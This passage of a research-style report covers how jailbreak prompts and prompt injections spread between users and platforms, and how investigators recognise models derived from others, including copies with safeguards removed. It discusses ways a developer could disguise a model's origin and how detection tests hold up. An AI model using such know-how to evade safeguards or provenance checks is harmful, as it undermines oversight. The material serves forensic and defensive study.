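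The threshold for grouping texts into a family also affects the results. At the main threshold, 14.8 per cent of successful break-ins used a text after the player had received a related one. Stricter and looser thresholds gave figures from 9.1 to 17.1 per cent. Shen and colleagues' threshold probably has a similar effect on how many small groups they count and when each group is first seen, since splitting a group can give its later part a new first-seen date.

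Comparing meaning instead of characters would catch more paraphrases and translations, but it would also match more prompts from people who had the same idea independently.

### Modelling what people used

A posting date doesn't show how many people used a prompt afterwards. Piet and colleagues tried to estimate how the popularity of jailbreak prompts changed over time using JailbreakChat, a website where users voted prompts up or down. They used 188 archived copies of the site from February to December 2023, which gave them dated vote counts for 76 prompts. For days without an archived copy, they estimated the votes by drawing a straight line between the nearest counts.

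Piet and colleagues used real prompts and votes but simulated the users. They assumed that novices choose a prompt with probability proportional to its net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), and that experienced users choose one with probability proportional to how fast its net votes are rising. Each simulated choice was equally likely to follow either rule.

Suppose prompt A has 300 net votes and gains one a day, while prompt B has 100 and gains nine a day. A novice picks A 75 per cent of the time, and an experienced user picks it 10 per cent of the time. If half the users are novices, A's overall share is 42.5 per cent. If four in five are novices, its share is 62 per cent, making A more popular than B. We can't tell from the votes which mixture is right.

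Piet and colleagues made ten such choices for each day, giving 3,000 of the roughly 3,900 jailbreak examples in their dataset. Most of the others are JailbreakHub posts that they had checked by hand. They added a randomly chosen harmful request to most of the examples, simulated or not. The abstract describes the dataset as "timestamped real user interactions", but this is misleading for most of the jailbreaks.

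Piet and colleagues treated the day a prompt received the most net votes as the day it appeared, and ignored its earlier votes. That date is reasonable for studying when a prompt became widely known, but it would be a mistake to use it to decide who had the prompt first.

The dataset was meant to test whether jailbreak detectors become outdated. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2 per cent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 per cent about nine months later. Piet and colleagues conclude that universal jailbreaks change slowly enough for a detector to keep up by retraining on its own labels. However, the dataset draws 3,000 times from 76 prompts, so each prompt appears about 39 times on average. This repetition may explain some of the apparent slowness, and real users might have altered the prompts more.

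### Later collections

More recent collections don't always record how the prompts travelled. For *PrompTrend* (2025), Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues collected 198 distinct prompts from Discord, Reddit, the code-sharing site GitHub and security forums between January and May 2025. Discord supplied 42.9 per cent of them, Reddit 31.3 per cent and GitHub 18.2 per cent. Gasmi and colleagues conclude that people develop jailbreaks on Discord before the prompts move to slower platforms.

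The researchers' data can't support that conclusion. They designed their system to track prompts over time, but the study reports a single snapshot, and its example of a jailbreak moving between platforms is hypothetical. A program also merged prompts with similar meanings, and the results then assign each prompt to one platform. The platform counts therefore leave out copies found elsewhere, which someone tracing a prompt would want to see. Discord's large share could also reflect where the researchers looked, and they covered only public forums in English.

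*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found heavy reuse in prompt injections placed on web pages. It grouped texts whose main words overlapped by more than 0.75, and 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of the instances. But 78.4 per cent of the injections were in content that the site's operator had added. One operator can put the same text on thousands of pages, so a common template hasn't necessarily spread between many people.

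The Tensor Trust records are much better for tracing because they show who received each text. Chen and colleagues analysed 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. Players could see every attack on their own account, the model's reply and whether the attack worked. Within a week, they reused 10.0 per cent of the attacks that had succeeded against them.

To check that players weren't just picking up whatever was popular, Chen and colleagues compared each text a player received with up to five others that had been circulating among similar players in the previous 24 hours but never reached that player. Players used only 0.03 per cent of these comparison texts within a week. They reused successful attacks quickly, with 81 per cent of the reuse over two weeks happening on the first day.

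Chen and colleagues then took about 300,000 attacks, leaving out very short texts, and looked at what each player had received before first using a text.

| Before the player's first use of the text | Share of attacks | Share of successful break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| The player had received the same text | 8.9% | 23.2% |
| The player had received a related text | 10.7% | 14.8% |
| Nobody in the game had used the text | 74.5% | 48.1% |
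| Others had used it, but the player had received neither it nor a related text | 5.9% | 13.8% |

The last row matters most for studies that have only texts and dates. At least 40 per cent of the attacks that repeated somebody else's earlier text came from players with no record of having received that text. Researchers with only texts and dates would probably infer that these players had copied the earlier attack. The players may have seen the text outside the game, used a second account, or thought of it themselves, and the log doesn't show which. It also doesn't show whether players who had received a text got it from that attack or from a friend.

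Some texts passed through several players. In 18 per cent of the cases where a player used a text after receiving it, the sender had also received it before using it. The longest chain ran through seven targets. The game made this easy by displaying the full text of every attack and rewarding players for attacking each other. The rates of reuse are therefore poor estimates for jailbreaks on the open internet, where people don't automatically receive prompts that have just worked.

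For commercial chatbots, the comparable records are in the companies' logs. Piet and colleagues wrote in 2025 that privacy restrictions made it infeasible to test their detectors directly on providers' traffic. Public collections of conversations are a partial substitute, but *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that some have no dates and others are concentrated in short periods, which prevents analysis over time.

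WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, includes dates. Piet and colleagues found 54 jailbreaks in the part they used, alongside 19,650 ordinary prompts. They read only the prompts that drew a harmful reply from another model, so they may have missed some. Even a complete count would not show where users got their prompts. A provider's logs have the same gap, because they record when someone pastes a prompt into the chatbot but not the forum or private chat where they found it.

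## How is a derivative recognised when its weights are available?

An investigator who has a model's file can compare its billions of weights directly with those of a suspected source. Reading what the uploader wrote about the model first takes less work and sometimes identifies the source.

### Declared records and their gaps

On Hugging Face, an uploader can describe a model on a free-text page called a model card and name its parent in a tag. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 declared links between a parent and a fine-tune among 1.86 million models. About 67 per cent of the models had a card, and half of those cards were shorter than about 240 words. In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) found that over 60 per cent of models on Hugging Face lacked information about their heritage.

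The records also get worse with each generation. According to Laufer and colleagues, a parent's card is on average about twice as long as its child's. The child's licence differs from the parent's in 15 per cent of recorded inheritances, usually because a permissive licence has replaced a restrictive one. A permissive licence on Tarn-Free would therefore be weak evidence of its source. Creation dates can also be wrong, because Hugging Face began recording them on 2 March 2022 and gave every older model that date.

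Some tags are wrong or incomplete. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) discarded entries that listed a model as its own parent. For merged models with several parents, it kept only the parent with the most downloads. This prevents double counting, but anyone tracing a flaw would need the other parents too.

Large developers' technical reports may mention ancestors that no tag records. *Model Maps* (2026) reconstructs the lineage of 15 model families by hand from such reports. This works only to the extent that the developers disclosed what they used.

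A file hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, is harder to fake. Two uploads with the same hash almost certainly contain the same file. But changing a single weight or quantising the model produces a completely different hash, so a mismatch doesn't show that two uploads are unrelated.

These gaps affect the counts of models without safeguards. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 telltale terms and went through everything published by 15 prolific producers. The search could have missed altered models that had innocuous names and came from other producers. Of the models it found, 4 per cent had metadata too poor to identify the original developer.

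Even a correct record may not name the person an investigator is looking for. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that produced altered models and 1,011 that redistributed them, and only 24 per cent of the producers did both. The account offering a copy of Tarn-Free therefore probably did not remove the safeguards itself. Records of use can help investigators trace where altered models end up. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub whose code or documentation pointed to an altered model, and 30 per cent of them used a single family, Dolphin.

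### Why weights carry ancestry

A developer who trains a model from scratch sets its weights to random numbers, then adjusts them step by step. The adjustments depend on the starting weights, and many different sets of weights work equally well. Two runs that start from different random numbers therefore end with different weights, even with the same architecture and data. Fine-tuning starts from a trained model's weights and usually changes them only a little.

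Cosine similarity can help distinguish a derivative from an independently trained model. It multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry, adds up the products and divides the sum by the geometric lengths of both lists. Identical lists score 1. Two independent lists of *n* random numbers centred on zero typically score within about 1/√*n* of zero, which is 0.00025 for 16 million weights. If fine-tuning adds a random change one tenth the size of the original weights, the new weights still score 1/√1.01, or about 0.995, against the originals.

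In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested whether shared data blur this distinction. They trained two models with the same architecture on the same dataset, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They applied four independence tests at four points in training, the last after 18 billion tokens. Fifteen of the sixteen p-values were above 0.05, and the lowest was 0.027, which is unremarkable among sixteen. The training was short by commercial standards, but the shared data did not make the weights look related, although they had that effect on the token preferences that Wu and colleagues compared.

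Each layer of a model contains thousands of units, which combine the layer's inputs and pass on a result. If someone reorders the units in a layer and moves all their incoming and outgoing weights with them, the model gives exactly the same answers, but the weights are in different places in the file. A simple comparison of a model with its own reordered copy can therefore give a similarity score near zero. A developer who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder its units with almost no effort.

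### Direct comparison of the weights

The simplest test lists all of each model's weights in one vector and calculates the cosine similarity between the two vectors. To allow for reordered units, researchers instead compare combinations of weights in which the order cancels out. Let the matrix *U* hold the weights leading into a layer's units and *D* the weights leading out of them. Reordering the units with a permutation matrix *P* turns *U* into *PU* and *D* into *DP*ᵀ. Since *P*ᵀ*P* is the identity matrix, the product *DP*ᵀ*PU* still equals *DU*.

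Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared both kinds of test with their own method, REEF, which uses the model's internal states. The scores below measure similarity between Llama-2-7b, an open-weight model from Meta, and altered versions of it.

| What happened to Llama-2-7b | All weights in one list | Order-independent combinations | REEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 5 million tokens | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
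| Fine-tuning on 1.8 billion tokens | 0.025 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuning on 700 billion tokens | 0.010 | 0.226 | 0.996 |
| Pruning of individual weights | 0.956 | 0.947 | 0.999 |
| Pruning of whole structures, then more training | 0.000 | 0.351 | 0.968 |
| Reordering | 0.000 | 0.192 | 1.000 |

Pruning means removing parts of a model to make it smaller. If someone removes only individual weights, the rest stay in place and every test works. If they remove whole units or layers, the matrices change shape, and the model's weights can no longer be listed and compared entry by entry with the original's.

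The sudden drop at 1.8 billion tokens probably has a similar cause. The order-independent score for the same model is 0.999, so its weights are almost certainly still recognisable. Adding even one token to the vocabulary would add a row to a matrix near the start of the list and shift everything after it. Zhu and colleagues compared weights layer by layer and could still link Llama 2 to Llemma, the model in the 700-billion-token row. So heavy fine-tuning can defeat a crude comparison, but it doesn't necessarily erase ancestry from the weights.

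Zhang and colleagues tested a model made by averaging the weights of three others. Using the simple list, they found a similarity of at least 0.998 between the merged model and each parent. But all three parents were fine-tunes of Mistral-7B, and another fine-tune of Mistral-7B that had no part in the merge might score almost as high. The figures therefore show that the merged model belongs to the Mistral-7B family, but not that the test can identify its parents.

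### Testing whether two training runs were independent

A similarity score of 0.2 or 0.6 is hard to interpret without knowing the scores of unrelated models. Zhu and colleagues therefore generate comparison cases from the model itself.

One test of whether a model, Corvid, descends from another, Tarn, relies on the arbitrary order of a network's units. If Tarn's random starting weights had been in a different order, ordinary training would have produced the same model with its units in that order. A shuffled copy of Tarn is therefore as plausible a result of Tarn's training as the real one. If Corvid is independent of Tarn, it should be no more similar to the real Tarn than to the shuffled copies. If it descends from Tarn, its units should line up with Tarn's in their original order, and shuffling Tarn's units should destroy the match.

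An investigator with both files shuffles Tarn's units *T* times and counts the shuffled copies, *k*, that match Corvid at least as well as the original does. The p-value is (1 + *k*)/(*T* + 1). With 99 shuffles, the p-value can't go below 0.01, however strong the match.

To get smaller p-values without millions of shuffles, Zhu and colleagues pair each unit in one model with a unit in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They then measure how well the pairing preserves the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation:

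*r* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*h*(*h*² − 1))

Here *h* is the number of units and *d* is the difference between a unit's position and its partner's. If five units in Tarn pair with units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4 in Corvid, the squared differences sum to 2 and *r* is 0.9. If they pair with units 4, 1, 5, 2 and 3, the sum is 22 and *r* is −0.1. Real layers have thousands of units, so even a modest correlation is very unlikely to arise by chance. A standard formula, *t* = *r*√((*h* − 2)/(1 − *r*²)), converts the correlation into a p-value.

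Each layer gives its own p-value. Fisher's method combines them by adding up −2 ln *p* over all *L* layers and comparing the total with a chi-squared distribution with 2*L* degrees of freedom. If each of 32 layers has a p-value of 0.1, which is unconvincing alone, the combined p-value is well below one in a million.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same architecture as Llama-7B. All 69 related pairs, out of 210 possible pairs, had p-values below about 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the computer to represent. The related models included Llemma, whose additional training amounted to 37.5 per cent of Llama 2's original training budget. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Meta's Llama 2 70B. Comparing the models' outputs worked much less well. The token predictions of two unrelated models were closer to Llama 2's than those of CodeLlama,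 which is derived from Llama 2.

This version of the test fails if Corvid's developers shuffled the units, so Zhu and colleagues developed a second version. Many models have two matrices in each layer, called the gate and up projections, whose units must be in the same order in both for the model to work. The researchers pair the two models' units once using the gate projection and once using the up projection, then check whether the two pairings agree. Shuffling changes both pairings in the same way, so they still agree if the models are related.

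The second version has no mathematical guarantee, but its scores for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values should be. To imitate a determined evader, the researchers took a fine-tune of Llama 2 and retrained this part of each of its 32 layers from scratch, one layer at a time. The test still recognised the retrained layer every time.

The test can also compare individual layers of models with different sizes. Meta had said it made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, and Zhu and colleagues worked out which of the larger model's 32 layers had probably supplied the smaller model's 28. They counted a match at a score below 0.0001. Comparing each layer of one model with each layer of the other takes 896 tests, so chance alone would produce about 0.09 false matches on average.

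In the invented case, a tiny p-value would show that Tarn-Free and Corvid share weights, but not whether one came from the other or both came from Tarn. Zhu and colleagues treat a model distilled from another's answers as independent, because the two started from separate random weights. A high p-value for Corvid would therefore not rule out that the start-up trained it on Tarn's answers.

### Comparing internal representations

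REEF examines how a model represents text internally. An investigator gives both models the same 200 statements and records each model's representation of each statement, which is the list of numbers it produces at a middle layer. The two models' lists may differ in length, so they can't be compared directly.

The solution is to compare relationships between statements. For each model, REEF makes a 200-by-200 table showing how similar its representations of every two statements are. If Tarn represents statements 3 and 40 almost identically and Corvid does too, that counts towards a match. The overall agreement between the tables is called centred kernel alignment, or CKA:

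CKA = tr(*K*₁*HK*₂*H*) / √(tr(*K*₁*HK*₁*H*) · tr(*K*₂*HK*₂*H*))

*K*₁ and *K*₂ are the two tables, *H* subtracts the averages, and tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The result lies between 0 and 1. Reordering the units leaves the tables unchanged, and a pruned model still gives a 200-by-200 table.

Zhang and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.96 between Llama-2-7b and its derivatives, and 0.24 between it and unrelated models. The gap depends on the statements used, and was about 0.8 with questions designed to test truthfulness and about 0.5 with a dataset of toxic language.

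REEF's results for merged models need more caution. Fusellm-7b starts from Llama 2 and learns from the predictions of two other models, and REEF scored its similarity to those two at 0.67 and 0.62. These scores are above the average for unrelated models but far below those of ordinary derivatives. For another merged model, Fusechat, the three scores are 0.9278, 0.9701 and 0.9991, and the same table lists the same figures in the same order for three pruned versions of Llama 2. This is probably a transcription error, so the Fusechat scores are poor evidence that REEF can trace such merges.

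*Beyond QA Matching* (2026), by a different team, retested REEF on 34 models. REEF separated related from unrelated pairs well, with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.97. But when it had to rank the possible sources of a suspect model, it put the right one first in only 15 of 22 cases, and in the top three in 21. REEF is therefore more reliable for narrowing the search to a few candidates than for identifying the source.

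The evidence on false positives also has a gap. Zhang and colleagues showed that REEF can distinguish models with the same architecture but different training data, but they didn't test models trained separately on the same data, like the pair that Zhu and colleagues made. Since training data influence how a model represents statements, such a pair could score well above 0.24 without sharing any weights.

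### Recovering the family tree

To reconstruct a family tree, an investigator needs to know which models are directly related and which came first. Horwitz and colleagues identify directly related models by the distance between their weights. They calculate the Euclidean distance between two models' corresponding weights in each layer, then average over the layers. In a test tree with 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between two models in the tree.

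Two models fine-tuned from the same parent usually differ more in their weights from each other than from the parent, because fine-tuning moves each one's weights in a different direction. But Laufer and colleagues found that the model card metadata of two such siblings is usually more alike than either's is to the parent's, so similar metadata is a bad guide to which model descends from which.

Distance is the same in both directions, so Horwitz and colleagues add a measure called kurtosis to find the parent:

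kurtosis = E[(*w* − *μ*)⁴] / (E[(*w* − *μ*)²])²

Here *w* is a weight, *μ* is the layer's average weight, and E is the average over all the layer's weights. The fourth power makes extreme values count heavily, so kurtosis is high when a layer has many outliers. In the researchers' experiments, outliers became more common during broad, general training and less common during specialised fine-tuning. So among specialised models, the one with the highest kurtosis is probably the ancestor.

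If the start-up let an auditor examine Corvid, the distances might be 2 between Tarn and Tarn-Free, 3 between Tarn-Free and Corvid, and 4 between Tarn and Corvid. The shortest tree would then join Tarn to Tarn-Free and Tarn-Free to Corvid. If Tarn has the highest kurtosis and Corvid the lowest, the order of descent is Tarn, Tarn-Free, Corvid. If Corvid were instead 3 from Tarn and 4 from Tarn-Free, Corvid and Tarn-Free would be siblings, both derived from Tarn.

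With more models, an algorithm looks for the tree with the lowest total distance, adding a penalty for each arrow that contradicts the kurtosis. Horwitz and colleagues tested this on sets of 105 image models, each with five family trees. The algorithm found 94 per cent of the links, with their directions, when the models had undergone full fine-tuning. Accuracy fell to 83 per cent when some had undergone LoRA, a less demanding kind of fine-tuning that adds small matrices to the frozen weights. On five real versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, the algorithm got one link wrong.

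The method assumes that every model has one parent, so it can't represent merged models. It also needs to be told whether each model had general or specialised training, and a wrong label can make it mistake the parent for the child. That matters for a suspect model like Corvid, whose makers might have continued general training on someone else's weights to disguise them. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) proposes mapping such relationships for all public models and points out that a directed path from parent to child also shows whose training data a model has inherited. That inference can be wrong if the method gets a direction wrong.

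### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

Cisco, which sells security products, offers a free tool that combines several weight comparisons. The tool first compares the models' architecture, without loading any weights. According to Cisco's announcement, the tool can confidently classify two models with identical specifications as related at this stage. But Cisco also says that a configuration file can't show whether the weights were copied. Among Zhu and colleagues' 21 models, 141 of the 210 pairs shared an architecture but no ancestry, so a match at this stage alone shouldn't count as evidence of copying.

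If the architecture is inconclusive, the tool calculates five measures from the weights:

- how similar the representations of different tokens are to one another
- how large the numbers in those representations are
- the values in the normalisation layers, small layers that fine-tuning barely changes
- how the overall size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last
- the cosine similarity of a sample of corresponding weights

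It combines these measures into a score from 0 to 1, leaving out any it can't calculate, and treats 0.70 as the threshold for a shared origin. It also compares the models' tokenizers but doesn't include the result in the score.

In Cisco's own test, the tool misjudged 4 of 111 pairs. All four involved drastic changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model down to 4 layers, and appear to be related pairs that the tool missed. If so, it recognised 51 of 55 related pairs and raised no false alarms among the 56 unrelated ones. That sample is small, however, and a tool with a 5 per cent false positive rate would still have about a 6 per cent chance of raising no false alarms on it. The tool can also compare a suspect with a database of about 150 base models, and at that rate a single search would produce seven or eight false matches.

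### The dispute over Pangu Pro MoE

At the end of June 2025, the Chinese company Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a "mixture of experts" model that passes each token through only some of its parts. Within days, a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed on GitHub that Huawei had derived the model from Qwen 2.5 14B, a smaller model by its competitor Alibaba. The group suspected "upcycling", in which a developer copies parts of an ordinary model to create the experts and then continues training.

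HonestAGI's main evidence came from the attention matrices, which determine how much each earlier token influences the current one. The group calculated the standard deviation of the weights in these matrices for each layer, producing a profile of how their spread changes from the first layer to the last. The profiles of Pangu and Qwen had a correlation of 0.927, which HonestAGI considered too high for independent models.

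Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation. It said it had not built Pangu by further training another company's model and had followed the licence terms of the open-source code it used.

Reordering a layer's units doesn't change the standard deviation of its weights, so that kind of disguise wouldn't affect the statistic. But the statistic reduces millions of weights to one number per layer, and critics objected that the same calculation also gave high scores for models that nobody suspected of being related. For example, if the standard deviations in five successive layers are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in one model and 1, 3, 4, 4 and 6 in another, the correlation is 0.96 because both sets of numbers rise. Two developers who use similar designs and training methods could easily get similar patterns across layers.

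The 0.927 figure is therefore weak evidence unless it is compared with figures for many unrelated models of similar design. Cisco's tool uses a related measure, the size of the weights by depth, but as only one of five measures. Matching the individual units of the two models, as Zhu and colleagues do, would be a much stronger test, because similar training methods don't make the units of separately trained models line up. A clear match would be very hard for Huawei to explain, though failing to find one would be less informative if very extensive retraining followed the suspected copying.

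The case of Llama3-V a year earlier was much simpler. In May 2024, a small team that included two Stanford students released the model, which can interpret images, as their own work. Users soon noticed that its code and structure closely matched MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from the Chinese company ModelBest and researchers at Tsinghua University. The Chinese developers tested both models on ancient characters from bamboo slips, which they had scanned and labelled themselves and never published. Llama3-V could also read the characters and made the same mistakes as their model, which shared public training data couldn't explain. The two students apologised, and the team withdrew the model.

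## How is a derivative recognised when only its answers can be seen?

If the start-up behind Corvid keeps its weights private, outside investigators cannot compare them with Tarn's, but they can send both models the same prompts and compare the answers. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so a derivative should still answer many prompts as its parent does. Unrelated models also give similar answers, however, so a black-box test needs an estimate of how similar two models would be if neither were derived from the other.

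### Counting matching tokens

Nikolić and colleagues give two models the beginning of a sentence and check whether both continue it with the same token. They use beginnings of 5 to 20 words written by other language models, and avoid any with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to", because almost every model would complete them the same way. If an API chooses its tokens partly at random, an investigator can repeat each prompt and use the most frequent answer.

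For *T* prompts *x*₁ to *x*_T, the agreement between a source model *f* and a suspect model *g* is

*μ* = (1/*T*) Σ 1[*f*(*x*ⱼ) = *g*(*x*ⱼ)]

The bracket is 1 if the two tokens match and 0 if they don't, so *μ* is the share of prompts on which the models agree.

No fixed value of *μ*, the suspect's agreement with the source, indicates descent, because heavy fine-tuning lowers it and similar training raises it. Nikolić and colleagues therefore also measure the suspect's agreement with control models, which have similar abilities to the source but are not the suspect's ancestors. For each control model *i*, with agreement *μ*ᵢ, they test the null hypothesis *μ* ≤ *μ*ᵢ against the alternative *μ* > *μ*ᵢ. They conclude that the suspect is descended from the source only if they can reject the null hypothesis for every control model.

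A z-test gives the p-values. In its usual form, with *p* as the average of *μ* and *μ*ᵢ, it is

*z* = (*μ* − *μ*ᵢ) / √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*T*)

Suppose an investigator sends 1,000 prompts to Corvid, Tarn and three control models, and Corvid gives the same token as Tarn on 52 per cent of the prompts.

| Control model | Agreement with Corvid | *z* | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | 3.1 | 0.0009 |
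| Second | 41% | 4.9 | 0.0000004 |
| Third | 38% | 6.3 | 0.0000000002 |

Nikolić and colleagues use the Holm–Bonferroni method to allow for repeated testing. With three controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/3, the next at most 0.05/2 and the largest at most 0.05. All three meet these limits here, so the test would identify Corvid as a derivative of Tarn. With only 100 prompts and the same percentages, the p-value for the first control would be 0.16, and the test would not identify Corvid as a derivative.

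If there is no particular candidate parent, the test first finds the model that agrees most with the suspect, then checks whether it agrees significantly more than all the others do. Nikolić and colleagues ran most of their experiments this way, on two collections totalling more than 600 models. The first contained ten well-known base models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and 100 fine-tunes of them. The second contained smaller and more varied models: 57 base models, 383 derivatives and 148 models with no known parent. For some models in the second collection, the researchers had to infer the parent from names, descriptions or similar weights, so a few labels may be wrong.

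| Prompts | First collection: precision and recall | Second collection: precision and recall |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100%, 81% | 95%, 56% |
| 1,000 | 99%, 86% | 94%, 68% |
| 2,000 | 98%, 89% | 92%, 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90 to 95 per cent and recall 80 to 90 per cent. More prompts would hardly have improved recall, because the true parent had the highest agreement in only 93 per cent of cases in the first collection and 89 per cent in the second.

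Precision falls as the number of prompts grows, because the test can then detect smaller differences in agreement, and small differences often have causes other than descent. Suppose Corvid is unrelated to Tarn but was trained on many of the same web pages, and agrees with Tarn on 48 per cent of prompts and with the closest control on 45 per cent. This gap gives a p-value of 0.09 with 1,000 prompts and 0.01 with 3,000, so with 3,000 the test wrongly classifies Corvid as a derivative.

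Nikolić and colleagues also tested the case in which an investigator already suspects a particular parent, and precision rose to almost 100 per cent. But they chose the incorrect suspects at random, so a false accusation occurred only when the test identified a wrong parent that happened to be the suspected one. Real investigators rarely choose a suspect at random. They suspect Tarn because Corvid already resembles it, so the lower precision figure is the safer guide.

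### When separate training looks like descent

The result also depends on the control models. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four, chosen at random, precision fell to 55 per cent in the first collection and below 10 per cent in the second. The second collection included models specialised in medicine and programming. If the suspect is a programming model and none of the controls are, any other programming model will look related to it.

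A larger set of controls doesn't solve the problem of shared training data. Pythia is a family of open research models, and its developers trained several sizes twice, once on a public dataset called the Pile and once on the same dataset with duplicates removed. Neither model in a pair descends from the other, yet in Nikolić and colleagues' data one pair agreed on 62 per cent of prompts, compared with an average of 33 per cent for base models.

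Kuditipudi and colleagues applied the agreement measure to a larger Pythia model, with 1.4 billion parameters.

| Compared with Pythia 1.4B | Relationship | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune for chat | Derivative | 82.1% |
| Fine-tune on software documentation | Derivative | 77.1% |
| Pythia 1.4B, duplicates removed | Trained separately | 79.8% |
| Ten control models | Unrelated | 48.8% to 64.5% |

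The separately trained model had higher agreement with Pythia 1.4B than one of that model's real derivatives did. A z-test against the ten controls gave a p-value of about 0.00001, which would normally count as strong evidence of descent.

Kuditipudi and colleagues used passages from the Pile as prompts. Most of these models had probably seen those passages in training, which may have raised the agreement. But the 62 per cent for the smaller pair came from the newly written sentences in the original test, so familiar prompts can't be the whole explanation.

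A control model trained on the same data as Tarn would make this kind of error less likely, because Corvid would be identified as a derivative only if it were closer to Tarn than to the control. Few developers train such a control, and outsiders usually can't. The 90 to 95 per cent precision therefore applies to collections in which few unrelated models are as similar to each other as the Pythia pairs.

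### Traces of the training order

Kuditipudi and colleagues get round this problem by testing for traces of the order in which a model saw its training examples. Developers usually shuffle the examples randomly before training, so two separate training runs would share an order only by chance. A model remembers recent examples slightly better than earlier ones, which leaves a faint record of the order in its memory. The researchers call this palimpsestic memorisation, after parchments that people scraped clean and reused but that kept traces of the older writing.

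The test needs the order in which the source model saw its examples. An investigator takes a random sample of them and measures how likely the suspect model finds each one. Some texts are easy for any model to predict, so the investigator divides this likelihood by the likelihood under an unrelated reference model. The test statistic is Spearman's rank correlation between the result and the example's position in the training order:

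*r* = corr(rank of log[*P*_suspect(*x*ᵢ)/*P*_reference(*x*ᵢ)], rank of *t*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is a training example and *t*ᵢ is its position in the training order. If the suspect descends from the source, it should assign higher probability to examples from late in training, so *r* should be above zero.

A small example shows why the p-values are exact. Suppose Tarn's developer samples five training examples, and Corvid's scores rank them in exactly the order Tarn saw them. Five examples have 120 possible orders. Tarn's training order was shuffled at random, so if Corvid has nothing to do with that training run, each order is equally likely. The chance of a perfect match is therefore 1/120, whatever data Corvid was trained on and however similar the two models are. By contrast, the p-values of Nikolić and colleagues measure how easily the choice of prompts alone could produce the observed difference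 in agreement. Someone still has to judge whether the controls are good enough for that difference to count as evidence of descent.

Real correlations are much weaker than in this example. Kuditipudi and colleagues typically found values between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a large sample. A correlation of 0.02 is unremarkable in a sample of 1,000, where its p-value is about 0.26, but in a sample of 100,000 the p-value is about one in eight billion.

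The test can tell the two Pythia 1.4B models apart. The original model had a p-value of about 10⁻²³ when tested against its own training order and 0.15 against its near-twin's. The near-twin had a p-value of about 10⁻²² against its own order and 0.96 against the original's. Six models trained on neither order, including Llama 3 and several versions of the open model OLMo, all had p-values above 0.1.

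The researchers then tested 29 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and a dozen OLMo models. They report p-values of at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases, though their detailed results include seven clearly higher values. Four of these are still strong evidence, at between about 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵. The other three came from fine-tunes of Pythia's 1.4-billion-parameter model, for which the test found little or no sign of their origin. All three models had become much worse at predicting the kind of text Pythia was trained on, so the fine-tuning had probably overwritten much of what the base model had learned.

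Long training doesn't necessarily remove the trace. One OLMo model trained on another 544 billion tokens after its first pass through the data, and the order of the data in that pass was still detectable with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. For a later version, trained on 2,300 billion more tokens, the p-value was below 10⁻⁴, but the researchers had to query four times as many tokens.

The test also revealed an apparent mistake in Pythia's documentation. The 2.8-billion-parameter model labelled as trained on deduplicated data showed no significant correlation with the order of that data (p = 0.91). It did correlate with the order of the data that still contained duplicates (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰), so someone had probably uploaded or labelled the wrong model.

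The test's exactness depends on the developer having shuffled the training examples and recorded their order. If Tarn's developer had put all the computer code at the end, an unrelated model that was good at code could show a correlation. Many developers train in several phases with different data, and the test then works within a phase whose examples the developer shuffled.

An outsider also has to trust the developer's record of the training order. Developers often refuse to publish their training data for legal or competitive reasons. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose the order of only one part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. The outsider would want proof that the record existed before anyone tested Corvid, because a dishonest developer could otherwise rank the articles by Corvid's answers and present that ranking as the training order.

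Like a match between weights, a low p-value doesn't show whether Corvid's makers started from Tarn itself or from Tarn-Free.

### Doing without token probabilities

If an API returns only text, an investigator can estimate the likelihood of a training example by giving the model the first few words and seeing whether it produces the next token. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on an OLMo model with 3 million examples. One answer per example gave a p-value of 0.00016, and four answers per example gave about 0.0000006. A single answer gives a very rough estimate, but the test uses only the ranking of the estimates, and the errors largely cancel over millions of examples.

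Testing a model with 64 million tokens is typically enough for a p-value below 0.001. The researchers estimated that this would have cost about $179 at the May 2025 price of GPT-4.1 mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models.

If an investigator can't query the suspect and has only text that it wrote, two further versions of the test are possible. The first searches the text for short phrases from the training data and checks whether more of them come from late in the training order. It needs a lot of text. For an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens, 0.025 with 1.28 million and 0.0003 with 19.2 million. After the model had trained for another 10 per cent of its steps, the figure for 19.2 million tokens rose to 0.044. Screenshots of NightDesk would contain far too little text. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that the method might help to estimate how much of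 the text on a whole social media platform comes from one model.

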